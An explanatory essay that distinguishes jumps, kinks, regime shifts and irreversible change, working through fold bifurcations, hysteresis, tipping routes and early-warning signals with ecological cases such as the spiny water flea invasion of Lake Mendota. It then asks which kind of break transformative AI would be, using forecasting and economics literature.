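# Sharp breaks in ecological and technological history, and whether transformative AI would be one

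## What counts as a break between before and after

A break is a sharp division between a before and an after. A shallow lake, for example, can stay clear for years, with plants covering its bed, and then turn murky with algae. The atomic bomb released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. An early estimate in Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* put the increase at about 6,000 years of earlier progress.

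These two changes are different, though the same word is used for both. The bomb raised a measured quantity far above its old trend. The lake shifted from one self-sustaining state to another, so it may not become clear again even if farmers then keep their fertiliser out of the water.

The word "break" can mean at least four different things. A jump, which some writers call a discontinuity, is a sudden change in the level of a measured quantity, far larger than expected from its past trend. A kink is a lasting change in the rate of a trend, with no jump in its level. A regime shift is a large, abrupt and lasting move from one regime to another. A regime is a characteristic way a system behaves, kept in place by the system's own feedbacks. An irreversible change is one that nobody can undo, whether it happened overnight or over centuries.

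### The four claims in small numbers

Suppose some quantity, such as a machine's top speed, rises by 2 a year: 100, 102, 104. Here are three ways the series might continue.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 |
| Jump | 100 | 102 | 104 | 144 | 146 | 148 | 150 | 152 |
| Kink | 100 | 102 | 104 | 114 | 124 | 134 | 144 | 154 |

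In the jump series, the trend predicted 106 for the fourth year, but the machine reaches 144. The old pace then resumes, so the lead over the old trend stays at 38. AI Impacts is a research group that studies past technologies to forecast AI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. The gain from 104 to 144 is 40, and the former rate was 2 a year, so the jump is worth 20 years.

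At first the kink looks much smaller than the jump. A reading of 114 where the trend predicted 106 could be mistaken for a good year. But the lead over the old trend grows by 8 a year, and by the eighth year the kink has overtaken the jump. Someone who searched the data only for jumps would rank these two series in the wrong order.

Both can be read off a chart without any theory of why the quantity changes. Identifying a regime shift requires some theory, most of which can be explained with four terms. A state variable is a quantity that describes the system itself, such as the amount of algae in a lake. An outside condition, which mathematicians call a parameter, affects the system without being part of it, as the inflow of nutrients does. Feedback is a loop in which a change in the system has effects that dampen or amplify that change. An equilibrium is a state in which the pushes on the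 system cancel, so the system stays there as long as outside conditions don't change. If the equilibrium is stable, the system returns to it after a small disturbance.

Feedback sustains both of the lake's conditions. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) describe the loops in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, a preprint that reviews eleven cases from magnets to energy systems. Abundant plants hold back the algae and keep the sediment from stirring, which keeps the water clear. In murky water, too little light gets through for plants to establish themselves. Neither condition has to be perfectly still. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* that the field's founding papers accepted cycles and even chaos as regimes.

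Suppose the quantity is the plant cover of such a lake. A stress, such as nutrient inflow, rises one step at a time and then comes back down, and the plant cover has time to settle at each step.

| Stress | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant cover | 104 | 102 | 100 | 40 | 41 | 42 | 43 | 106 |

The cover slips by 2 a notch and then collapses. Bringing the stress back to 2, where it started, restores almost nothing: the cover is 43 where it used to be 104. It recovers only at 1. This is hysteresis, the property that undoing the cause does not undo the change until conditions have gone back well past the point where it happened. The two readings at stress 3 are worth a second look. The same outside condition goes with a cover of 102 on the way up and 42 on the way down, so the lake has alternative stable states there, and only its history settles which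 one it occupies. (Why a smooth rise in stress should produce a cliff at all is a question about bifurcations, points at which a small change in a condition alters the number or the stability of the possible steady states.)

This lake eventually recovered. If the cover had stayed in the forties even at zero stress, the change would also have been irreversible. Irreversibility is a stronger claim and needs its own evidence.

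A change can also be irreversible without having any of the other features of a break. A rainforest could gradually lose its specially adapted tree species, one at a time, and Krueger and colleagues estimate that new species would take hundreds to thousands of years to emerge. For societies, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) propose a workable test in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. A change is "practically irreversible" if no group could reverse it, even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Electricity meets this test because removing it now would very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale. They treat nuclear weapons as a case of lock-in, a state that persists because leaving it has become costly or impossible. They say the same of the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, so a change's permanence evidently has little to do with its importance.

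### How abruptness depends on the measurement

Whether a change counts as abrupt depends partly on who measures it and how, including the time scale they use. Monthly readings might show the jump from 104 to 144 as a steep but steady rise, in twelve steps of a little over 3 each. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date the industrial revolution from the middle of the eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth. That is longer than most people's lifetimes, but it looks like a sharp corner on their chart, which begins in 2000 BCE. Scientists also disagree about how long a new regime must last to count as one. Coral reef researchers ask for at least five years, according to Rocha and colleagues, and oceanographers expect decades. Even the textbook example of the lake is open to dispute. Krueger and colleagues cite work in which algae rise in proportion to nutrients once the data span several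 years.

The choice of quantity and trend matters as much. AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of progress in land speed records when it fitted one straight line to them. When it split the same records into several straight trends, it found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. A narrow enough quantity will jump almost by definition. For example, the number of scooters of a given brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress by AI Impacts' measure. Such jumps are uninteresting, so the group excludes them and looks for quantities that people were already trying to improve.

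Whether a series appears to break also depends on the axis. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as the distance from 32 to 64. Take a series that doubles every year: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64. On an ordinary axis the last step looks like a sudden jump, since its gain of 32 is more than all the earlier gains combined. On a logarithmic axis the whole series is a straight line. A forecaster who extrapolates the average past gain, 6.2 a year, will count the final doubling as about five years of progress in one, while a forecaster who expects steady doubling will count it as one year of progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* generally assumed either a linear or an exponential trend, so each jump it reports depends on that choice.

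Some breaks are visible even on a logarithmic scale. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world output and war-making capacity with both axes logarithmic, which should flatten almost any curve, yet the industrial revolution still appears as a sudden steepening. They note that it looks even more dramatic with a linear vertical axis.

### Ice and magnets

People who call a change a break often mean that it was abrupt, large, fast, critical and irreversible all at once, but these are five different properties. An abrupt change happens within a short time or a narrow range of some outside condition. A large change makes a big difference between before and after, and a fast one makes that difference in little time. Physicists use "critical" to describe a system, not a change, at a point where its parts begin to act together over long distances and a small push has effects far away.

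Melting ice is a simple example of a change that is abrupt with respect to temperature but slow in time. At the melting point, its density jumps from that of a solid to that of a liquid. But ice must absorb heat to melt, and its temperature stays constant while it does, so a frozen pond can take weeks to thaw. The change is also fully reversible, because removing the same heat turns the water back into ice.

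The onset of magnetism, by contrast, is a critical transition without a jump. In the standard model, each atom in a metal carries a tiny magnet that points up or down. Neighbouring magnets tend to line up, but heat keeps scrambling them. As the metal cools, the aligned patches spread. At the Curie temperature, each atom's influence reaches across the whole sample, although every atom still acts only on its neighbours. Below that temperature, the metal as a whole has a magnetisation, which grows continuously from zero as the metal cools further.

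Even here, whether there is a break depends on which quantity is measured. The metal's magnetisation changes smoothly at the Curie temperature, while its responsiveness to an outside magnetic field can change abruptly there. In metal held below the Curie temperature, the magnetisation flips at one field strength as the outside field rises and at another as it falls. This is called hysteresis, a word physicists coined for magnetised iron, and it is how magnets store information.

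Breaking material shows the same independence. Krueger and colleagues describe a bundle of fibres under a growing load, in which each fibre that snaps passes its share of the load to the others. If all the fibres are equally strong, the bundle fails at once and without warning. If their strengths vary widely, damage builds up gradually with no single catastrophic point. The critical pattern, in which the cascades of snapping fibres grow larger as the collapse approaches, appears only when the variation in strength is intermediate.

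Some of the confusion comes from vocabulary. Rocha and colleagues note that physicists reserve "critical" for continuous transitions, while ecologists typically use it for transitions where hysteresis is plausible, which is nearly the opposite. The meaning of "tipping point" has also drifted, and some definitions allow gradual change. Krueger and colleagues examined eleven cases and concluded that abruptness, criticality, hysteresis, irreversibility and predictability "do not typically occur together". Evidence for one is therefore poor evidence for another.

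### Transformative AI, and why the kind of break matters

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016) introduced this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, while explaining the priorities of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His more detailed version lists three ways AI could bring about such a transition. AI could do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that drives the transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of all wages in 2016. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition directly.

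The bar for calling AI transformative is very high, and Muehlhauser complains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition imagine something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than those from the Black Death and both world wars. He also explains that the forecast was about when such an impact might be more or less locked in, with the impact itself still to come, so a break of that kind would have two dates, possibly far apart.

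Karnofsky's definition specifies the size of the change but doesn't require a jump, although he calls the two historical revolutions permanent and allows that AI might transform the economy quickly. Other writers have built a particular kind of break into the term. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal require productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical average (reported in Wladawsky-Berger 2025), which is a kink. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone focus on practically irreversible change and reserve the label "radically transformative" for anything on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines the term by capability alone, as machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans. Such machines could exist for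 some time before any economic series changed.

Forecasters care about the difference because each kind of break calls for different preparation. AI Impacts lists what a large jump would make possible: one party could gain a decisive advantage over all others, or a single deployment could matter more than everything before it. Both arguably require a jump, so the case for planning around them is only as strong as the case for expecting one. Lesser transformations can serve as warnings if they come first, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that preparing without such warnings would be quite different. Hysteresis and irreversibility bear on a separate question, whether switching the systems off or regulating them late would restore the earlier state of affairs.

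*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* recounts how the debate among forecasters shifted from whether AI progress would be fast or slow to whether it would be continuous. It quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI that is merely very powerful before AI that is incredibly powerful, so that growth of, say, 50% in world output comes before growth of 100%, probably by some years. This path is continuous only in the technical sense, since an economy that grows by 50% a year doubles in under two years. AI Impacts makes a similar point about a loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Each step would be only a little faster than the last, so strictly there would be no jump, but if the growth became fast enough, the people living through it would have trouble telling the difference.

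## How slow change in conditions can cause a sudden change of state

The imaginary lake lost 2 points of plant cover at each early notch of stress and then 60 points at the next, though that notch was no bigger than the others. An equation with one state and one outside condition is enough to produce a cliff of this kind:

dx/dt = a + x − x³

The state x could be the murkiness of a lake, with negative values for clear water and positive values for murky water. The outside condition a could be the inflow of nutrients. The derivative dx/dt is the speed at which x changes, so a positive value means the water is getting murkier. The term x is an amplifying feedback, which makes murky water murkier and clear water clearer. The term −x³ counteracts this feedback; it is negligible when x is near zero and dominates when x is far from zero.

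### The fold, step by step

The system is in equilibrium when dx/dt is zero, so a = x³ − x. When a is zero, the equilibria are −1, 0 and 1. An equilibrium is stable if x returns to it after a small change. At x = −0.9 the right-hand side is −0.17, so x falls back to −1, and at x = −1.1 it is 0.23, so x rises back to −1. At x = 0.1 it is also positive, so x moves away from 0 and does not return. Clear water at −1 and murky water at 1 are therefore stable, while the state at 0 is unstable. A lake that starts below 0 ends up clear, and one that starts above 0 ends up murky.

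For negative x, x³ − x rises to a peak and then falls as x increases. The peak is where the slope, 3x² − 1, is zero, at x = −1/√3 (about −0.577), and its height is 2/(3√3) (about 0.385). While a is positive but below this height, the equation has two negative solutions, the clear state and the watershed, which move closer together as a slowly increases.

| Condition a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.385 |
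|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear state | −1.00 | −0.88 | −0.79 | −0.63 | −0.58 |
| Watershed | 0.00 | −0.21 | −0.34 | −0.52 | −0.58 |
| Gap between them | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0 |

At a ≈ 0.385 the two merge, and beyond it neither exists. Mathematicians call this a fold, or a saddle-node bifurcation. At the fold the right-hand side factorises into −(x + 0.577)²(x − 1.155), which leaves only one other resting place, so x has to move from about −0.58 to about 1.15. A slight further increase in nutrients therefore shifts the lake by 1.73, while the whole rise in a up to that point had shifted the clear state by 0.42.

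Reversing the small increase in a does not make the lake clear again. The lake is still murky when a is back at 0.3, with x ≈ 1.13, and even at a = 0, with x = 1. Because the equation is symmetrical, the murky state lasts until a ≈ −0.385, where it merges with the watershed from the other side and x drops from about 0.58 to −1.15. Both states are possible between the two folds, a range of a that is 0.77 wide, which explains the hysteresis in the earlier table.

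The range of a that allows two stable states widens as the feedback gets stronger. If kx replaces x in the equation, the folds sit at plus and minus 2(k/3)^1.5. Halving k from 1 to 0.5 moves them from ±0.385 to ±0.136. At k = 0 they disappear, leaving one steady state for every value of a and a smooth response throughout. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) gives the same condition for a more realistic lake model, in which nutrients flow in, wash out, and are recycled within the lake. Two stable states are possible only if recycling, at its steepest, increases faster with the nutrient level than washing-out does. Finding an amplifying feedback in nature therefore doesn't prove that a system can jump between states, because the feedback may be too weak to create two stable ones. According to the paper, shallow lakes can show strong hysteresis, while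 deeper ones may respond smoothly.

The Sahara may be a large-scale example of a fold. Summer sunlight in the northern hemisphere has changed gradually over the past 9,000 years because of small variations in the Earth's orbit, but the Sahara changed abruptly from vegetation and lakes to desert about 5,000 years ago. Climate models reproduce this abrupt change if they include a feedback in which vegetation increases rainfall and rainfall supports more vegetation.

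### The ball in the valley

Scheffer and colleagues also use a now-standard picture, in which the state of the system is a ball rolling without momentum over a landscape. For the equation here, the landscape is the curve V = −ax − x²/2 + x⁴/4, and its downhill slope at each point equals dx/dt. Valleys are stable states, and the top of the hill between them separates the starting points that lead to one valley from those that lead to the other. Raising a tilts the landscape until the valley for the clear state flattens out and the ball rolls into the other valley.

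In the picture, as a rises from 0 to 0.3, the height of the hill above the floor of the clear valley falls from 0.25 to 0.025, while the resting state moves only from −1 to −0.79. A biologist who measured only the water would miss this change and report a slightly murkier lake. Scheffer and colleagues call the size of the valley resilience, meaning the largest disturbance the system can take without ending up in the other state. They stress that resilience can shrink with little visible effect.

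A system with one variable has such a landscape, but a system with several usually doesn't, according to Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*. For example, no landscape can represent predator and prey numbers that rise and fall in a repeating cycle, because a ball cannot roll downhill all the way round a loop and arrive where it started. Mathematicians use a substitute called the quasi-potential. They add weak random noise to the equations and work out what share of its time the system spends in each state, and the states it visits often count as low ground. The quasi-potential has valleys and passes that merge at a bifurcation much as they do in a one-variable landscape, but it assumes mild noise and loses its meaning when rare, very large disturbances dominate.

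The ball picture also leaves out space, since a single ball stands for a whole lake or forest. In some models that include space, different patches organise themselves or shift at different times, and the abrupt response becomes gradual.

### From collapsing fisheries to a general theory

The valley entered ecology as the "domain of attraction", in Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*. Holling argued that ecologists paid too much attention to equilibria and too little to how far a system could stray and still come back. His evidence included the fisheries of the Great Lakes. The catch of lake trout in Lake Michigan fluctuated around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose noticeably for four years, and then collapsed, with the fish close to extinction by the 1950s. The apparent trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasitic newcomer that was still scarce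 at the time. In Holling's reading, fishing had already used up the population's resilience, and if the lamprey had not come along, some other surprise would have done the same. (The catch figures exaggerate how step-like such declines were, as he admitted.)

Holling also distinguished resilience from stability, which he defined as a quick and steady return to equilibrium. The spruce budworm, an insect that devastates Canadian fir forests in occasional outbreaks, is very unstable in this sense. But the outbreaks renew the forest the budworm feeds on, and both the insect and the forest persist because of them.

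The term "alternative stable states" has two uses, which Beisner and colleagues (2003) trace to different traditions. Population ecologists, following Lewontin (1969), held the environment fixed and asked how many communities could occupy it. The other use, which dates to May's *Thresholds and breakpoints in ecosystems with a multiplicity of stable states* (1977), concerns what happens to an ecosystem as its environment changes. In the valley picture, the first use is about moving the ball and the second is about tilting the ground. Beisner and colleagues say this double meaning caused part of the dispute among experimenters over what would count as evidence.

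Meanwhile the French mathematician René Thom had classified the ways valleys can merge and vanish as a landscape slowly changes shape. The fold is the simplest, and the fold with an adjustable feedback k is the next. His work became known as catastrophe theory, and in the 1970s enthusiasts applied it to aggressive dogs, stock-market crashes and prison riots. Critics, notably Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann in 1977, objected that the enthusiasts promised far more than their evidence could support, and the name fell out of favour. The mathematics is still accepted, although it applies most naturally to systems that do have a landscape.

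By 2001 Scheffer and colleagues were using one diagram of a folded curve to describe lakes, reefs, woodlands, deserts and oceans. A large shift alone could be a steep but ordinary response, so as proof of a fold they wanted repeated shifts, a known feedback that holds each state in place, and a model in which that feedback is strong enough to do so.

### Noise, shocks and speed

The fold model assumes that conditions change very slowly and that nothing else disturbs the system. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes the fold from two other routes to a sudden shift, random noise and fast change in conditions. Hastings and colleagues list several more, including a single large shock.

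If a system has two stable states, small random pushes will sooner or later add up and carry it over the hill between them, even if conditions don't change. The typical wait grows exponentially with the height of the hill. Suppose the wait at a = 0 is of the order of e²⁰, or about half a billion units of time. At a = 0.3, where the hill is a tenth as high, the exponent falls from 20 to 2 and the wait to roughly 7 units, though the formula is only rough for a hill that low. Noise can therefore push the system out of its state well before conditions reach the fold. It can also carry the system back, since the old valley is still there. Ashwin and colleagues cite Sutera's simple model of the Earth's energy balance, in which random weather flips the climate between warm and cold about every 100,000 years. The average interval matches the record of the ice ages, but the model doesn't explain their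 regular rhythm.

A shock causes a sudden change of state when one push exceeds the gap between the resting state and the watershed. At a = 0, the lake in the equation recovers from any push smaller than 1, but at a = 0.3 a push of 0.45 is enough to change its state. Hastings and colleagues give the asteroid impact of about 65 million years ago as the outstanding example of a shock. Smaller pushes can have the same effect if each arrives before the system has recovered from the last.

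Caribbean coral reefs show that the effect of a shock depends on the condition of the system as well as the size of the shock. In the account of Scheffer and colleagues, nutrient pollution and overfishing of plant-eating fish had left sea urchins as the main check on algae. A hurricane did extensive damage in 1981, but the urchins kept the algae down and coral began to return. Then a disease killed most of the urchins, and algae overgrew the reefs. The same disease might have mattered much less on a reef that still had its fish, though observers naturally blame the last event in such a chain. Timing can also matter in a system that cycles, because a shock that is harmless at one point in the cycle may be fatal at another, when the population is close to a threshold.

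Conditions that change too fast can cause a shift even if the old stable state never disappears. Ashwin and colleagues show this with another short equation, dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, in which the condition λ rises at a constant rate r and μ is a positive constant. When μ = 1, each fixed value of λ gives a stable state at x = −1 − λ and a threshold 2 units above it, past which x does not return to that state. As λ rises, the stable state and the threshold both move down but stay 2 units apart, so the stable state never disappears or becomes less stable.

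The variable y = x + λ measures x from a moving reference point, which shows whether x can keep up. The equation becomes dy/dt = y² − 1 + r. At r = 0.5 this has a stable solution at y ≈ −0.71, so x follows its moving target at a steady distance of 0.29. As r increases, x trails further behind. At r = 1 the stable solution and the watershed for y merge at zero in another fold, this time caused by the speed of the change rather than its level. At any higher speed, x loses its target for good.

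*Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) analyses a model in which a herbivore can die out because its food grows too well. Rabbits, for example, eat more as plants become more abundant, but only up to a point, because they can't graze on plants that are too tall and avoid overgrown bushes for fear of predators. If plant growth speeds up slowly, the herbivores multiply and keep the plants short. If it speeds up quickly, the plants outgrow them before their numbers can catch up. The herbivores then eat less, the plants grow taller still, and the herbivores disappear, even though they could have lived indefinitely under the new conditions.

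How fast conditions change can determine whether an evolving population collapses. *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems* (Chaparro-Pedraza, 2021) simulates a population that collapses at a stress level of 1.95 if it cannot evolve and at 2.2 if it can. When stress rose to 2, between these two thresholds, the evolving population survived if the rise took 100 days but collapsed if it took 50, because adaptation lagged behind. In a variant where adaptation reduced survival less, the fast rise still caused a collapse, but the population later recovered without any reduction in stress.

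Slowing the change in conditions helps only when the threshold is a speed of change rather than a level. Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek (2016) write in *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* that a system taken through a dangerous bifurcation will shift however gently conditions change. Real cases can combine these routes. For instance, noise can lower the speed of change at which a system fails to keep up.

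### Past the threshold but not yet gone

If a in the first equation rises just past the fold, to 0.395, the clear state no longer exists, but x still changes slowly near −0.58, where the right-hand side is only 0.01. Mathematicians call this remnant of the vanished state a ghost. A lake that starts at x = −1 takes about 23 units of time to get near the murky state, or about 71 if a is 0.386. By comparison, a small disturbance at a = 0 halves in about a third of a unit. The delay grows with the inverse square root of the overshoot, so it is longest when a is barely past the fold.

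Cutting nutrients can still save the lake while it lingers. If a falls back to 0.3 before x has climbed past the watershed, which reappears at −0.34, the lake returns to clear water at −0.79. If x has already passed that point, the same cut leaves the lake murky. The outcome depends on how long the overshoot lasts relative to how fast the system changes. Hastings and colleagues regard this as an important difference between ecology and much of physics, and cite coral reefs as a system that fairly quick action could rescue after it has in effect already tipped.

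In the herbivore model, O'Keeffe and Wieczorek found points of no return, after which reversing the trend in conditions no longer prevents the collapse. They also found cases where the reversal itself causes a collapse that would not otherwise have happened, which they call return tipping.

Lingering also makes the cause of a shift harder to find. Hastings and colleagues describe systems that look settled for a long time and then shift even though conditions have not changed recently, or at all. An investigator who searches the months before the shift for a trigger may find nothing, because the decisive change happened long before or because the system was never in a steady state.

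### Slowing down as a warning

As a system approaches a fold, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. In the first equation, a small displacement u from the clear state x changes at a speed of roughly (1 − 3x²)u, so it shrinks at a rate of 3x² − 1. This rate is 2 when the clear state is at −1, about 0.86 when a = 0.3, and zero at the fold, where x² = 1/3.

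Researchers can rarely disturb a whole ecosystem just to time its recovery, but they can use its response to natural random disturbances instead. When the effects of each disturbance fade more slowly, they accumulate, so the variance of the readings increases. Each reading also retains more of the one before, which increases the autocorrelation, a measure of how closely successive readings resemble each other. For weak noise of constant strength, the variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate, and the correlation between readings one unit of time apart is e raised to minus that rate.

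| Condition a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 2.00 | 1.32 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Variance, relative to a = 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 10.5 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

More than three-quarters of the way to the fold, the variance has only a little more than doubled, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a short record. It rises dramatically only in the last stretch, when noise may already have pushed the system into the other state. The signal also depends on conditions changing much more slowly than the system recovers, which becomes harder to satisfy as recovery slows. Scheffer and colleagues wrote in 2001 that early-warning signals were difficult to obtain. Many researchers have since reported rising variance and autocorrelation before transitions, but Hastings and colleagues judge that these classical indicators often fail to give reliable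 forecasts.

The indicators can raise false alarms, because both will rise in a system with no threshold if the outside noise becomes more persistent. They can also miss a real fold if the observer measures the wrong quantity. For example, if one ecosystem drives another and the second is about to tip, measurements of the first will show no sign of it, however long the record.

The theory gives no reason to expect a warning for several of the ways a system can change suddenly. One is a single large shock. Another is noise, which can push a system out of a state whose stability has not changed for centuries, leaving no trend to detect. The theory also gives no reason to expect a warning before rare, very large disturbances, disturbances that do harm only at one point in a cycle, or shifts at the end of a long transient.

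Fast change is a partial exception. In the moving equation the recovery rate is 2√(1 − r), which falls gradually towards zero only if the speed r rises gradually. A sudden acceleration past the critical speed produces no such warning, and tests with λ held fixed would find a recovery rate of 2 at every level of λ. Hastings and colleagues report that machine-learning methods have shown some promise in anticipating such shifts, but nearly all existing theory of early warning concerns slow change towards a bifurcation under weak, well-behaved noise.

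## How a newcomer can remake a system

Folds, shocks and noise act on a system's existing parts. When a snake species reaches an island, or a predatory crustacean reaches a lake, the system gains a new part that starts as only a few animals. What happens next depends mostly on whether they multiply.

### The growth threshold

Suppose ten animals arrive and their number multiplies by 1.3 each year. There are 13 after one year and 138 after ten. After about 35 years there are 100,000, which might be the smallest population a survey could detect. If nothing slows their growth, they reach 10 million less than 18 years later. If their number multiplies by 0.9 each year instead, three or four animals remain after ten years and none after about 22.

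The growth threshold is a factor of 1, at which the animals only just replace themselves and nothing visible happens. The table gives the average size of a population that starts with ten animals.

| Yearly factor | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.01 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 27 | 210,000 |

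No field biologist could tell the first row from the last after a year, or even after ten.

Crossing a growth threshold is different from crossing a fold. Suppose crowding slows the animals' population growth, so that their number N is multiplied each year by R/(1 + N/M), where R is the factor when they are scarce and M is 100 million. If R is 1 or less, the population falls to zero. If R is above 1, the population settles where the yearly factor equals 1, at N = (R − 1)M, which is 100,000 when R is 1.001, a million at 1.01 and 30 million at 1.3. The final population therefore rises smoothly from zero as R passes 1, much as a metal's magnetisation does as it cools below the Curie temperature. There is also no hysteresis, because if R drops back to 0.99 the animals die out, however many there were.

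Growth by a constant factor can look like a sudden change. With R at 1.3, surveys find nothing for 35 years and then millions of animals, so an observer would look for a recent cause. Ecologists call the early period the lag phase. The same arithmetic applies to anything that makes more of itself, including infections, neutrons in a chain reaction and, according to some arguments, AI systems that improve AI.

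While a newcomer's numbers are small, bad luck can wipe it out even if each animal more than replaces itself on average. Suppose each animal leaves a random number of successors that averages 1.3 and follows the Poisson distribution, the standard one for independent chance events. A single founder's line dies out about 58% of the time. With ten founders, the chance that all their lines die out is below half a percent. If the average is only 1.01, all ten lines die out about four times in five.

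### When small populations shrink

The factor can also depend on the number of animals. In some species, individuals do worse when they are scarce, for example because they can't find mates or defend themselves as a group. This is called the Allee effect, after the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee. If the effect is strong enough, a population below a critical size shrinks in a place where a larger one would thrive.

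Suppose a population is multiplied each year by 0.9 when it is below 50 animals and by 1.3 when it is above. Ten animals released once will die out. If ten arrive every year, the population goes 10, 19, 27, 34, 41, 47, 52, and after passing 50 in the seventh year it can grow without new arrivals. If only four arrive every year, it levels off at 40 and never reaches 50. A port that cut its accidental imports from ten a year to four would prevent this invasion, while a cut from ten to six would only delay it.

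The Allee effect also produces alternative stable states, like those in the previous section, because the island can stay empty or stay full under the same conditions. People can therefore remove the animals without catching every one, since a population reduced below 50 will die out by itself.

In *Rewriting the history of the invasive spiny water flea in North America*, Kontou, Ascough and colleagues (2026) describe an Allee effect in the spiny water flea, a small predatory crustacean. The animal can clone itself, and as few as ten eggs can found a fast-growing population. But it is much more successful at reproducing sexually, and at building up a bank of resting eggs in the mud, when its numbers are high.

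### The spiny water flea in Lake Mendota

In the autumn of 2009, researchers found the spiny water flea in Lake Mendota, beside Madison, Wisconsin, at more than 150 per cubic metre, among the highest densities on record. Large amounts of phosphorus from farms feed the lake's algae, but the water had stayed fairly clear because a small crustacean, *Daphnia pulicaria*, ate the algae. *Daphnia* is also a preferred prey of the spiny water flea.

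Walsh, Carpenter and Vander Zanden (2016), in *Invasive species triggers a massive loss of ecosystem services*, compared the lake's records from before and after the invasion. The biomass of *D. pulicaria* fell by 60%, and visibility in the water fell by 0.9 metres. The total biomass of grazers rose by 17% because other species took over some of the space, but these filter algae less efficiently. When a lake is compared only with its own past, some change other than the invasion could always explain the difference. The obvious alternative here is an increase in phosphorus, but the amount flowing in showed no clear change and the concentration in the water fell.

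According to a statistical model of Lake Mendota, repairing the lake would require a 71% cut in phosphorus inflow, which would cost between $86.5 million and $163 million over 20 years. An earlier survey found that local households would together pay about $140 million for one more metre of water clarity. Kontou and colleagues quote almost the same repair range as a cost "per lake", which is misleading because the estimate is for Mendota, an exceptional lake.

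Vander Zanden, Gorsky and colleagues (2024), in *Nine Lessons about Aquatic Invasive Species*, describe conditions that may have favoured the spiny water flea. In the late 1980s managers stocked the lake with walleye and pike to eat the smaller fish that eat *Daphnia*, and a coincidental die-off of one of those smaller fish helped. *Daphnia* multiplied and the water cleared by about a metre. For about two decades the lake had abundant prey for the spiny water flea and few fish to compete with it. The invader then returned the lake to something like its condition before the stocking. Vander Zanden, Gorsky and colleagues put the loss of *Daphnia* at over 90%, well above the 60% in the 2016 paper.

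The change also spread to parts of the lake that the predator does not affect directly. Algae bloomed more heavily in spring, more dead matter sank, and bacteria decomposing it used up the oxygen in the deep water two weeks earlier in the season.

The prey has evolved since, though researchers disagree about how. Gillis and Walsh (2017), in *Rapid evolution mitigates the ecological consequences of an invasive species*, collected *Daphnia* from six invaded and four uninvaded Wisconsin lakes and raised them under identical conditions, so that any differences left in the third generation would be genetic. *Daphnia* from the invaded lakes were 15% larger at maturity and produced 39% more offspring, although the researchers had expected them to be smaller because the predator prefers large *Daphnia*. Such changes should help *Daphnia* recover faster each spring, when the predator is scarce, and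 the lake records are consistent with this. But the same records, which run to 2015, still show a marked loss of water clarity, so these changes had not restored the lake.

Different lakes may have had different *Daphnia* to begin with. Landy and colleagues avoided this problem by hatching old eggs from Mendota's own mud. They found no significant change in size at maturity or number of offspring, but the newer animals were less attracted to light, which would keep them deeper and safer by day. *Evolutionary change in metabolic rate of Daphnia pulicaria following invasion* (Rani, Burton and colleagues, 2022) compared 11 genetic lines from 1990–1997 with 11 from 2015–2019 and found a metabolic rate 7.4% lower in the later group. The effect is small, its range of uncertainty extends almost to zero, and its cause is unclear. The evidence for larger bodies and bigger broods, the traits that would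 help the lake most, therefore comes from the comparison between lakes.

### The same animal in other lakes

In most other lakes the spiny water flea is scarce or only moderately common, and Vander Zanden and colleagues know of no notable effect on water clarity in most of them. Trout Lake, in northern Wisconsin, seemed to be changing as Mendota had. The water flea invaded in 2014 and the water became murkier, but the flea's population has since collapsed and the water appears to have cleared. That is evidence against hysteresis, at least in Trout Lake. We can't tell whether Mendota would recover in the same way, because the water flea is still there.

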